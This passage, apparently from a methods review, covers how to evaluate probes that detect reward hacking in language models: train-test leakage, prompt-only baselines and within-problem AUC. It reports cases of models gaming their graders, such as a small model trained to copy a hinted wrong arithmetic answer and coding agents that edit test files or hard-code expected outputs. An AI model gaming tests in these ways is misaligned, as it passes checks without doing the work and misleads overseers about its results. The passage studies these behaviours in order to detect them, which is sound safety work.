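Reward-hacking data can have either problem. Rollouts of the same problem often share a label, in which case a random split inflates the score. But a random split can also lower the score if the data is balanced so that every problem has five hacked and five honest rollouts. If two rollouts of each problem are held out at random and both are hacks, the training set has three hacks and five honest rollouts of that problem. A prompt-only probe that has memorised each problem's hack rate in the training set therefore gives the two held-out hacks a low score. It gives two held-out honest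 rollouts a high score, and if one of each is held out, it gives them the same score. The AUC of such a probe would be 0.15. On balanced data, a prompt-only score far below 0.5 suggests that rollouts of the same problem are in both the training and test sets.

### When the main score hardly changes

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Their main results use a split by problem. They also tried a split by trace, in which 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with at least one training trace. The AUC barely differed between the two splits. It was 0.817 by trace and 0.814 by problem for the smaller model, and 0.817 and 0.809 for the larger one.

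The choice of split did change a more detailed result. Subhnil and colleagues sorted incorrect traces by resampling the model's continuations from several points in each. In a near miss, the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested. Other traces contained a fatal step, after which the right answer was practically unreachable. The probe rated traces with a fatal step as probably correct more often than it did near misses. After controls for trace length, difficulty and two other variables, the difference for the smaller model was +0.085 under the trace split and +0.037 under the problem split. The group had decided in advance to count only a difference above 0.08 as an effect, so the leaky trace split would have turned a negative result into a positive one. For the larger model, the difference exceeded 0.08 under both splits (+0.119 by trace and +0.125 by problem).

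The probe may still have used information about the problem, even though its AUC was stable. When the group removed the influence of five variables (including trace length, difficulty and problem source) from the smaller model's probe scores, the AUC on held-out problems fell from 0.814 to 0.729. Some of the score under the clean split therefore came from features that the probe could apply to unseen problems.

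In Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, testing a probe on problems it was trained on made almost no difference to its performance. The dataset has 500 arithmetic word problems with two to four steps. Each problem has a clean version of the context and at least one version with a wrong result inserted at an earlier step, which a linear probe has to detect. Across five model configurations, the AUC was at least 0.991 with ordinary cross-validation and changed by no more than 0.003 when all versions of a problem stayed in the same fold.

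This agreement is unsurprising because every problem appears with both labels, so knowing the problem barely helps to predict the label of a given version. The probe's evidence was also strong enough to outweigh anything it memorised about a problem. But the agreement does not rule out that the probe depends on templates. Twelve template functions generated all 500 problems, so a fold that holds out whole problems still contains templates the probe has trained on. Goel and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by leaving out one of their five error types at a time, and the AUC on the omitted type stayed above 0.91 for every model.

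### Running the prompt-only probe under two splits

A team can separate the two faults by fitting the same prompt-only classifier twice, once with rollouts split randomly between the training and test sets, and once with all rollouts of a problem kept in the same set. The labels, features and amount of training data should be the same both times. The drop in score from the random split to the problem split measures how much the classifier gained from memorising individual problems. Any score above 0.5 on the problem split, beyond sampling error, reflects predictive content in the prompt.

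If the classifier scores 0.80 under the random split and 0.52 under the problem split, the model's hack rates differ a lot between problems, but this classifier cannot predict them from the text of a new problem. Reporting the activation probe under the problem split removes most of the difficulty. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.78, splitting by problem barely helps, and the team needs to balance the labels or compare rollouts of the same problem. Scores near 0.5 under both splits suggest that hack rates are similar across problems, provided the classifier is flexible enough to memorise each problem's rate. On balanced data, the random-split score may fall below 0.5 for the reason above, and the size of the drop has no simple interpretation.

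The score under the problem split is only a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from the prompt. With one rollout per problem, the two splits are identical, so comparing them can reveal only near-duplicate problems.

The wording of a prompt can still predict the label under a grouped split. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that counted words did so with an AUC of 0.993 on 400 items, although no prompt body appeared in more than one fold. Prompt length alone gave 0.595 and shuffled labels gave 0.515. The split also still matters after a confound is removed. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), balancing the topics of a set of homepages fixed the topic confound but left leakage between rows from the same snapshot. The paper recommends treating the two problems in separate rounds of cleaning.

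The activation probe should also be tested on both splits. If its score falls along with the prompt-only score, it was probably relying on memorised problems too.

### Near-duplicates, templates and shared names

Splitting by problem works only if items that are predictably alike count as the same problem. In ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, several questions concern the same person. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested a small neural network that predicts from a Llama model's hidden states whether the model's answer is correct. Its AUC was 0.646 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split, and 0.810 when questions were assigned at random, although no question appeared twice. A detector that works by deleting keywords from the question gained only 2.5 points from the random split. Tong and colleagues note that they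 also switched from cross-validation to single held-out sets, which may explain part of the difference.

Training and test data can also share an item that appears in the responses. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and labelled a response wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. They kept all responses to a prompt in one fold, but the same identifier could still appear in responses to different prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the identifiers alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.983. A classifier that has seen an invented identifier in training can recognise it without using anything else in the response. They therefore ran further tests with responses grouped by identifier.

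For coding data, this means putting every variant of a task in one group, including versions with altered tests or different instructions. Problems from one template also belong in one group, as do repair tasks from the same repository if the claim is about new repositories. When items are related in several ways, a team can link any two that share a template, repository or source problem, and keep all items connected by a chain of links on the same side of the train-test split.

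Finding near-duplicates that don't share a label requires a similarity measure, such as the overlap of word sequences or the distance between text embeddings. The team links any two problems whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and groups them in the same way. If the threshold is too low, chains of weak links can join most of the dataset into one group, which makes a split impossible. *Refnd* (2026) applies a threshold to peptides (short protein chains) and aims to keep test sequences less than 50% identical to anything in training. Under a random split, many test peptides had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. *Refnd* also plots each test item's similarity to its nearest training item, which is a useful check for programming problems too.

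*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* assigns groups to sides of the split with a hash, a fixed function that turns a group's name into a number. Each group then stays on the same side when the dataset grows, whereas a random shuffle with a fixed seed would silently reassign groups. Kirin recommends checking that no group appears on both sides, but this check is reliable only if the identifiers are correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, also by Kirin, 195 mathematics items had identifiers built from row numbers, which collided between subjects and crossed the split. A probe that picks the best of several candidate answers scored 0.669 on that split and 0.627 on one without those items.

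### Resampling problems, not rollouts

Even with a clean split, test-set rollouts of the same problem are not independent. Suppose the model that hacks some problems 80% of the time and others 20% of the time attempts 100 problems 50 times each. Treating the 5,000 rollouts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 percentage points for its overall hack rate. This is too narrow, because the measured rate also depends on how many often-hacked problems happened to be among the 100, and more rollouts of the same problems do not reduce that uncertainty. The correct interval for the hack rate on problems of this kind in general is about ±6 points. Intervals for an AUC can be too narrow for the same reason.

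The usual remedy is a bootstrap over problems. The team randomly draws as many problems as the test set contains, with replacement, includes all rollouts of each problem drawn, and recomputes the AUC. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare an activation probe with a prompt-only probe, it scores both on the same draws and takes the difference each time, as Li and colleagues do when they compare classifiers with and without hidden states.

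The correction matters most when a few problems supply many of the examples. In Yen's data, 67 positive cases came from 63 different people, so resampling people instead of individual cases barely changed one interval, from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

This bootstrap does not retrain the probe, so it does not show how much the result depends on which problems the probe trained on. Kirin rechecked the gain of about 0.05 from hidden states in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* by randomly reassigning questions to folds 31 times. The gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in only 16 of the 31 assignments. When the gain over a prompt-only probe is this small, a team should repeat the comparison with several assignments of problems to folds and report all the results.

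## A planted arithmetic loophole: a prompt-only probe at chance

In the small experiment on a planted grading bug, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with about half a billion parameters, against a faulty arithmetic grader until the model learned to cheat, then tested whether linear probes could separate its hacks from its honest answers. A probe on the last prompt token scored 0.565, close to the shuffled-label control's 0.54, so the prompts barely predicted hacking. A probe on the response scored 0.998. This is the pattern one would hope for from a real detector of behaviour, but comparing two numbers in plain text also caught every hack.

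### The faulty grader

The model had to evaluate an arithmetic expression from left to right and write the result after four hash signs. It was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a program and shifts the model towards answers that score above their group's average. With a correct grader, accuracy under random sampling rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

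The experimenter then made the grader also accept the "all-plus" value, the wrong answer you get by reading every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, the correct answer is −5 and the all-plus value is 55. At first the model never produced an all-plus value, so training had no hacks to reinforce. To make the hack more likely, the experimenter printed the all-plus value in the prompt as the answer from a previous attempt, added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms so that honest arithmetic failed more often. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0 to 1 and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0. The model had stopped calculating and wrote only the hash signs and the copied number.

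The experimenter sampled answers from the trained model, labelled each one hacked or honest, and fitted a logistic regression at every layer. They kept all answers to the same prompt on the same side of the train-test split.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean activation over the generated tokens, best layer | 0.998 |
| Activations at the first few generated tokens | 0.996 |
| Activation at the last prompt token | 0.565 |
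| Activations, with shuffled labels | 0.54 |
| Size of the numerical answer | 0.98 |
| The model's probability for its own output | 0.91 |
| Whether the answer equals the hint | every answer classified correctly |

The 0.996 is no early warning, because a hacked answer is only a few tokens long and the copied number is already among them.

### Why the prompts revealed so little

Every prompt contained a hint as part of the task format, so the hint's presence could not separate hacked answers from honest ones. If only half of the prompts had contained one, a classifier that searched for the hint's wording would have scored close to 1, because the trained model copied almost every hint it was given and would have had nothing to copy in the other half.

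The numbers and signs still varied between prompts, and so did the size of the hint's error, because the all-plus value exceeds the correct answer by twice the sum of the subtracted numbers. A model that checked whether the hint was plausible might copy it less often when the error was large, and a prompt-only probe could then predict some hacks by counting minus signs. The probe scored 0.565, which suggests that this model did little checking of that kind.

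Prompts can leak the label even when the hack rate is near 1, because a few prompts may supply all the honest answers. Expressions without a minus sign could cause this. If each of the seven operators is equally likely to be a plus or a minus, one expression in 128 has no minus sign, and its hint is the correct answer. Labelling answers by correctness would record those copied hints as honest. Once the model copies nearly every hint, they could make up most of the honest class, so anyone repeating the experiment should leave such expressions out.

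### Was the decision made during sampling?

The experimenter took the 0.565 to mean that whether the model copies is determined during sampling and is not encoded in its representation of the prompt. This must be true when two answers to the same prompt have different labels, because they share the same vector at the last prompt token. But the evidence does not establish the broader claim about what the model has computed by the end of the prompt.

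An AUC measures only differences between examples. Suppose the model copies with probability 0.95 on every prompt. Before it writes anything, it is already almost certain that it will hack, and its activations at the last prompt token may strongly encode the tendency to copy. A probe that compares prompts would still score 0.5, because the tendency is equally strong on all of them.

The experimenter could check this by reading off the probability that the model's first output token is a hash sign, for every prompt, with no labels or training. A hacked answer begins with hash signs, while an honest answer that shows its working begins with a calculation. The output layer computes next-token probabilities from the final-layer vector at the last prompt token, and it does so linearly apart from a rescaling step. If the probability of a hash sign were high and nearly constant across prompts, the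 model would be strongly disposed to copy before sampling began. If it were near one half on every prompt, the experimenter's interpretation would hold. If it varied widely between prompts, the probe would have missed something.

A tendency that is constant across prompts can still change during training, so comparing checkpoints may reveal it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained linear detectors for three components of a precursor to reward hacking, using activations from before the answer. Held-out AUROC peaked between 0.85 and 0.90. On a fixed set of inputs, all three components became detectable well before hacking became established. The labels describe what the model expresses when questioned directly, not whether an answer is a hack, so the scores are not comparable with 0.565. Still, they make it likely that some reward hacking leaves a trace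 before the first output token.

### Other explanations for the 0.565

The score may simply be imprecise. For a classifier with no information, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives the usual large-sample approximation, in which the AUC is normally distributed around 0.5 with

variance = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test examples in the two classes. With 100 hacks and 100 honest answers, the standard deviation is 0.04. With 180 hacks and 20 honest answers, a more likely mix for a model that hacks nearly all the time, it is 0.07. In the second case, a probe with a true AUC of 0.65 would score 0.565 or lower roughly one time in ten. It would take about 150 independent examples of each class before a score of 0.565 differed significantly from 0.5. An earlier checkpoint, from the moment when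 about half of the answers were hacks, would supply more honest examples, but in this run that moment lasted only a step or two.

The experiment also used only one training run. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so a run with a different random seed might produce a model that copies on long subtractions and calculates on easy sums. The prompts would then predict the label, even though the task and the grader were the same.

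Model size may also matter. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) looked for signs of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) in the activations of seven models and found none at any token position in models below 400 million parameters. In larger models where probes worked, the signal was already present before the first generated token. Qwen2.5-0.5B is only slightly above that threshold. Its activations did separate the answers once it had begun writing, so it was not too small for probes in general. But a larger model might work out that the hint is wrong while processing the prompt, and its response could then depend on the problem.

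Finally, a linear probe may be too weak to detect a signal in the prompt. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, tried to predict one of its labels from the question text alone. On the same 84 questions, GPT-4.1 mini without training examples was at chance, while TF-IDF with labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.797. Ranking the questions by the recipe used to construct them gave 0.974. Testing only the language model would have missed this signal. In the arithmetic experiment, a small decision tree would be a useful second probe, with the number of minus signs, the size of the hint and the gap between the hint and the correct answer as inputs.

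### Patterns that need both the prompt and the response

A dataset could contain an artifact even if the best possible prompt-only probe scored exactly 0.5. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue that a failed partial-input baseline rules out only the patterns it could have found in the part of the input it received. They demonstrated this with pairs of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral, and six more pairs completed the scheme. On a dataset made up of just these nine pairs, a classifier needs both words to do better than guessing, and with both it can be right every time.

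The same thing can happen with hacking labels. Suppose a dataset has two prompt templates and two kinds of response, and all four combinations are equally common:

| | Code begins with a comment | Code has no opening comment |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | hacked | honest |
| Template B | honest | hacked |

Each template has a hack rate of 50%, so a prompt-only probe scores 0.5. Half of the responses with an opening comment are hacks, so the comment alone doesn't predict the label either. The template and the comment together determine the label, although neither has anything to do with cheating. A team could create this pattern by accident while trying to balance its data. If one version of the model writes opening comments and another does not, the team might take hacks from the first version and honest answers from the second for template A, and do the reverse for template B.

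A linear probe on activations can use the pattern if the model's nonlinear layers have combined the template and the comment into one feature. Comparing answers to the same problem would not reveal this, because within template A the comment predicts the label perfectly. The team would have to test the probe on new combinations, such as hacks without a comment under template A.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. Their hypothesis-only classifier was right on 70.1% of SNLI examples. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. For instance, with the extra word "camera", the classifier correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. Similar premises in the training data describe children smiling at a camera.

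### When the output gives the label away

The gap between 0.565 and 0.998 shows that something after the prompt predicts hacking. In the arithmetic experiment, it was the number in the answer. All-plus values are larger than correct answers, so size alone scored 0.98, and checking whether the answer matched the hint scored perfectly. The probe might still have detected something more general than copying, but no answer in this dataset could have shown it. Comparing the answer with the hint requires someone to know about the loophole in advance, but so did labelling the probe's training data.

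A high output-only score means something different from a high prompt-only score. The hack happens in the output, so the output should predict the label, and a simple check that succeeds mainly makes the probe unnecessary. The probe's validity is in doubt when the predictive feature is incidental to the hack, as the size of the number is here. A probe that had learned to flag large numbers would fail on a loophole that rewarded a small one. The experimenter could test for this by planting a hint smaller than the correct answer and scoring the existing probe without retraining it.

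Until someone runs such a test, the 0.98 from answer size does not prove that the probe relied on size. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same point about inference datasets, where a classifier that succeeds on part of the input shows only that a model with the full input could ignore the rest. In that study, full-input models largely succeeded on a set of examples that partial-input models failed, so the full-input models were using the context.

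The experimenter also tried to produce a hack that a simple check would miss. The new grader required at least four lines of working but did not check whether the steps were right, so a model could have invented a calculation that ended in the hinted number. The model never learned to do this. The hack rate reached 0.06 once and fell back to zero, while true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experimenter concluded that probes add little on tasks with a checkable answer, because anyone can recompute the answer. This argument is convincing for arithmetic but weaker for code, where the only available tests may be the ones the model has exploited. Output-only baselines for code have to be more elaborate. Jiang and colleagues used features of the program's syntax tree, TF-IDF on its text, a fine-tuned code model and a flag for edited tests.

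### Answer-only audits of hallucination probes

The same difficulty arises with probes for hallucination. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step supplies documents and the model answers from them. An answer counts as hallucinated if the documents do not support it, so a detector should need both the answer and the documents.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura fed finished answers to a model in three ways: alone, with the question, and with both the question and the documents. On PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about long financial filings, a probe on hidden states reached an AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) of 0.97 with the full input. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of positive examples, not 0.5. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above chance. If half of the answers are hallucinated, that is an AUPRC of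 about 0.88 without any documents to check the answer against. The remaining signal was small but real, and Magata and Shimomura call the result a mixed regime rather than a pure artifact.

Answer length probably explains part of it. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, and half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. The quartiles they report imply that ranking answers by length alone gives an AUC of at least about 0.69.

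How much the answer reveals depends on who wrote the wrong answers. Magata and Shimomura found that the answer alone did nearly as well as the full input when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers on request. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report a similar problem with HaluEval, which uses answers generated by ChatGPT. A baseline that only compared wording reached 0.98 on HaluEval. Their probe scored 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 when the studied model wrote its own.

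A probe can also pass this kind of check. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when it was tested on ranking responses of similar length. The arithmetic experiment could use the same method by comparing hacked and honest answers within narrow size bands, if the two classes overlap enough in size.

Another approach is to edit the output instead of withholding part of the input. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, replaced the final answer of each reasoning trace with the correct one and left the reasoning untouched. The scores of several text-based detectors changed substantially, so those detectors had depended more on the final answer than on the reasoning they were supposed to judge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) removed the question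 and found that some predictions changed sharply while others barely changed, so a single probe can rely on the question for some examples and on the answer alone for others.

Studies differ on whether activations add anything to the output. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the probe in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) beat the best single output-level signal by 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC in three model families. In *Detection Without Correction*, measures of output confidence beat activation probes in every model above 410 million parameters.

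## Coding agents that edit their tests: comparing attempts at the same problem

In the arithmetic experiment, every prompt offered the same loophole, and the prompts could hardly predict which answers were hacks. Programming problems differ much more in difficulty and in how easily a model can cheat on them. Jiang and colleagues allowed for this in *HACKTRACE* by scoring their probes mainly on pairs of rollouts of the same problem. A classifier given only the problem must score both rollouts the same, so the prompt-only check is built into the metric. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a separate prompt-only probe.

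### Two settings and two labels

The agent, Qwen3-8B, produced 173,561 rollouts on competitive-programming problems from CodeContests. Each rollout has up to three turns of at most 600 tokens each. The agent receives the problem and a test file and replies with complete files. If the tests fail, it gets feedback from the test run and tries again.

In the editable setting, the agent may change both its solution and the test file. In the read-only setting, it may change only the solution, so it can cheat only by hard-coding expected outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases. Both system prompts tell the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The read-only prompt adds that a program that recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues described this shortcut in the prompt because an earlier version, which said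 only that the tests were read-only, produced no cheating in 160 rollouts.

The attempt label covers every shortcut, and the success label covers only those that pass the visible tests. A human annotator who could not see the judge model's labels audited 305 test rollouts and agreed with the attempt label on 97% of them.

The training set has 133,009 rollouts of 375 problems, and the test set has 40,552 rollouts of 315 other problems.

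| Test set | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 190 | 125 |
| Rollouts | 15,200 | 25,352 |
| Attempted shortcuts | 2,478 (16.3%) | 5,466 (21.6%) |
| Problems with an attempted shortcut | 155 | 88 |
| Successful exploits | 333 (2.2%) | 4,304 (17.0%) |
| Problems with a successful exploit | 20 | 73 |
| Share of successful exploits on the top three problems | 80% | 14% |

### The within-problem AUC

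For a problem p, let H be its set of hacked rollouts and N its set of honest ones, and let s be the detector's score. The AUC for that problem is

AUC_p = (1 / (|H| |N|)) Σ φ(s(a) − s(b)), summed over all a in H and b in N

where φ is 1 if the difference is positive, ½ if it is zero and 0 if it is negative. Jiang and colleagues compute this for every problem that has both kinds of rollout, and then take the plain average, so every such problem has the same weight.

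A score that depends only on the problem makes every φ equal to ½, so the result is exactly 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

Bulut shows how the two metrics are related:

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC

Here λ is the share of all pairs of one hack and one honest rollout that come from the same problem. The within-problem term in this equation weights each problem by its number of pairs. The *HACKTRACE* test set has 7,944 attempted shortcuts and 32,608 honest rollouts across 315 problems, and by a rough count λ is below 1%. As in the earlier 80/20 example, pairs from the same problem hardly affect the pooled AUC.

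Researchers in online advertising had a similar problem years earlier. A model can get a high pooled AUC by learning which users click on a lot of ads, but this doesn't help choose an ad for a given user. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) therefore computes an AUC for each user and averages them, weighted by the number of ads each user saw.

Within-problem AUC only changes how researchers evaluate a probe, so a probe trained on all rollouts together may still put weight on features that indicate a problem's hack rate. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness in diffusion language models, addresses this by subtracting each problem's average activation before fitting the probe. A linear probe's average score is then the same for every problem, so it gains nothing from learning which problems the model usually solves. But computing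 the average requires several attempts at each problem, so the method doesn't work for a monitor that has only one attempt at a new problem.

### Where the two metrics differ

Jiang and colleagues compared their probes with a prompted monitor. They gave Qwen3-8B the problem, the original tests and the final files, asked whether the submission took a shortcut, and measured how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". They also fitted simpler classifiers to the final files. The probe in the table is their MultiMax version, which averages the eight highest token scores.

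| Detector | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC | Within problem and turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| TF-IDF on the final files | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.949 |

Most of the prompted monitor's drop from 0.922 to 0.785 probably comes from how the within-problem average weights the two settings, rather than from prompt leakage. The monitor's within-problem AUC is 0.995 in the read-only setting but only 0.672 in the editable setting. Editable problems make up 65% of the problems in the within-problem average but supply only 31% of the hacks. Weighting the two settings by their share of hacks instead raises the within-problem figure to about 0.89.

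It is fairer to compare pooled and within-problem AUC in one setting at a time. With editable tests, the monitor's AUC is 0.790 pooled and 0.672 within problems, so comparisons between problems raised its pooled score. Some of this gap may also come from weighting, since problems with many hacks count for more in a pooled AUC. In the read-only setting, the two metrics differ by only 0.002.

The pooled AUC can also be lower than the within-problem AUC. With editable tests, TF-IDF scored 0.878 pooled and 0.946 within problems. A likely reason is that words specific to a problem, such as variable names, shift the scores of all its rollouts together. This adds noise to comparisons between problems but doesn't affect comparisons within a problem.

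A high within-problem AUC also doesn't show that a probe detects anything subtle. A logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final code and tests scored 0.985, almost the same as MultiMax. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions contain a comment about the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues accept that activations add little accuracy in that setting, but argue that they are useful before the code is complete and as a training signal.

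The metric also does not prevent leakage from the labelling procedure. One baseline used features of how the agent had changed the test file. In the read-only setting these features never vary, so the baseline should score exactly 0.5, but a variant of it scored 0.883. The variant had an extra feature recording whether evidence was present, which was set only for rollouts that the judge model had examined. At first, the judge examined only rollouts that passed the visible tests or changed them, and all others counted as honest. The extra feature therefore revealed part of the label, and it differed between rollouts of the same problem. Without this feature, the baseline scored 0.500.

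### Successful exploits on three problems

When the tests are editable, 80% of the successful exploits come from three of the 190 problems, which probably account for only about 2% of the rollouts without a successful exploit. Without using the code, a classifier that flagged only the rollouts of these three problems would catch 80% of the exploits and raise false alarms on about 2% of the other rollouts. Its pooled AUC would be ½ + (0.80 − 0.02)/2 = 0.89.

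A real detector has to find these problems through features it learned on other problems, so it may not reach this figure. Still, the results suggest that some detectors benefit from comparisons between problems. CodeBERT, a small language model for code that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on the success label, scored 0.929 pooled and 0.737 within problems. MultiMax, trained on the same label, scored 0.996 and 0.968, so it depended much less on these comparisons.

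The within-problem figures for this label are also imprecise. They average over the 20 problems that have a successful exploit, and 17 of those have only about 67 exploits in total, or roughly four each. These 17 problems carry 85% of the weight in the average but contain only a fifth of the positive examples. For TF-IDF, the 95% interval runs from 0.693 to 0.868.

Merging the two settings adds another leak. The success rate is 17.0% with read-only tests and 2.2% with editable ones, so a classifier given only the setting would predict success with a pooled AUC of 0.67. The attempt rates are much closer, so the same approach would predict attempts with an AUC of 0.54.

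The success label also causes problems in training, because it counts failed attempts to tamper with the tests as negative examples, and most attempts fail. On editable tests, detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on this label often ranked attempted shortcuts below honest rollouts of the same problem. The lowest within-problem AUC was 0.133, for a probe that reads the finished files in a separate pass. The same kind of probe scored 0.998 when they trained it on the attempt label.

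The mix of training data could have caused this reversal, because 97.6% of the successful exploits in the training set came from the read-only setting and involved no test edits. Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained two kinds of probe only on rollouts with editable tests. Probes trained on the success label scored 0.435 and 0.177 at detecting attempts, while those trained on the attempt label scored 0.983 and 0.992. The choice of label therefore accounted for much of the reversal.

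### A prompt that permits shortcuts

In the read-only setting, removing the permission to take shortcuts cut the share of rollouts that took them from about 22% to 0.9%. Jiang and colleagues collected 4,000 rollouts with this neutral prompt on the 125 read-only test problems, and 37 of them took shortcuts.

Suppose a team merged 1,000 rollouts from each prompt, with these hack rates:

| | Hacked | Honest |
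|---|---|---|
| Prompt permits shortcuts | 220 | 780 |
| Neutral prompt | 9 | 991 |

There are 229 × 1,771 = 405,559 pairs of one hacked and one honest rollout. A classifier that gives every rollout with the permission a higher score ranks 220 × 991 = 218,020 of them correctly. It ties on the pairs that share a prompt, which number 220 × 780 + 9 × 991 = 180,519. Its AUC is

(218,020 + 180,519/2) / 405,559 = 0.76

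The ceiling formula derived earlier gives the same result. A probe on this dataset could therefore score 0.76 by detecting a few sentences in the system prompt.

When the agent could edit the tests, removing the words "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" from the prompt did not reduce cheating. The agent took a shortcut in 19.5% of rollouts, compared with 16.3% under the original prompt. On an equal mix of rollouts from the two prompts, a classifier that saw only the prompt could reach an AUC of only about 0.53, and it would have to score the neutral prompt higher to do so. Jiang and colleagues conclude that test editing depends on whether the agent can edit the tests, not on the permissive wording. However, the two experiments are not quite parallel, because the read-only version also removed an explicit description of the shortcut.

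Leakage also depends on which two wordings a team mixes. When Zhong and colleagues loosened their strict prompt for the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate rose from 54% to 66%. An equal mixture of those two prompts has a ceiling of only 0.56.

This kind of leak remains in within-problem AUC if the same problem appears under both prompts. On a problem where the agent cheats only with permission, a classifier that detects the permission has a within-problem AUC of at least 0.75. Comparing only rollouts with exactly the same prompt, including the system message and the test file, removes the leak.

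The main *HACKTRACE* data may contain a small leak of this kind. Two difficulty tiers use the same problems with different visible tests, and one tier includes a test with a deliberately wrong expected value, so an honest solution must fail it. Jiang and colleagues group rollouts by the problem's name and statement, which can put both versions in one group. If the agent cheats more often on the version with the wrong test, a classifier could score above 0.5 by reading the test file in the prompt.

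For the neutral prompts, they avoided the difficulty by keeping the rollouts separate and applying the existing probes without retraining. None of the prompts in the neutral read-only set contain the permission, so a probe that relied on it would have nothing to detect. MultiMax scored 0.978 within the ten problems that had a shortcut. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the main test set, it caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the honest rollouts. This is good evidence that the probe did not depend on the permission, although 37 shortcuts are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely.

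### Problems with only one kind of rollout

The within-problem AUC is defined only for problems with both hacked and honest rollouts, which excludes 76 of the 315 test problems. The agent never attempted a shortcut on 72 of these and always did on the other four. The remaining 239 consist of 155 editable and 84 read-only problems.

The 72 problems without hacks still matter for a deployed monitor, because it can raise false alarms on them. A detector could give high scores to every rollout of a difficult but honestly attempted problem without changing the within-problem AUC.

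Even on the problems that remain, within-problem AUC doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across problems. Suppose hacks score 0.9 and honest rollouts 0.8 on one problem, while hacks score 0.3 and honest rollouts 0.2 on another. The within-problem AUC is 1, but a monitor with a single threshold can't catch the hacks on the second problem without also flagging every honest rollout on the first. If both problems have the same number of hacks and the same number of honest rollouts, the pooled AUC is 0.75.

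Jiang and colleagues therefore also report how many hacks each detector catches at a fixed false alarm rate. They chose one threshold for all problems using half of the test problems, then tested it on the other half. At a 1% false alarm rate, MultiMax caught 92% of the hacks in the full test set and 71% in the editable setting. The logistic regression on simple file features caught 93% in the editable setting, although its within-problem AUC there was only slightly higher than MultiMax's (0.991 compared with 0.981). The prompted monitor caught 6% in that setting.

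Another way to recover the missing information is to measure comparisons between problems separately. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for scores based on how confident a model is in each token. It reports a within-question AUC and how often the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. Across five models and four measures of confidence, averaged over three benchmarks, the scores were always better at comparing questions than at comparing answers to the same question. Reporting both figures for a reward-hacking probe would show how much it has learned about problems without counting that as evidence that it detects behaviour.

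Weighting problems equally prevents a few heavily hacked problems from dominating the result, but it also makes a problem with a single hack count as much as one with fifty. Bulut also weighted problems in two other ways, by number of failures and by number of mixed pairs, which made it possible to check whether the conclusion changed.

### Later turns have different prompts

Two rollouts of the same problem start from the same prompt, but by the second turn their contexts differ, because each now also contains the agent's earlier code and the test results. In the read-only setting, the feedback after a failure includes the first visible test case that failed and its expected output, which is what the agent needs to hard-code that case.

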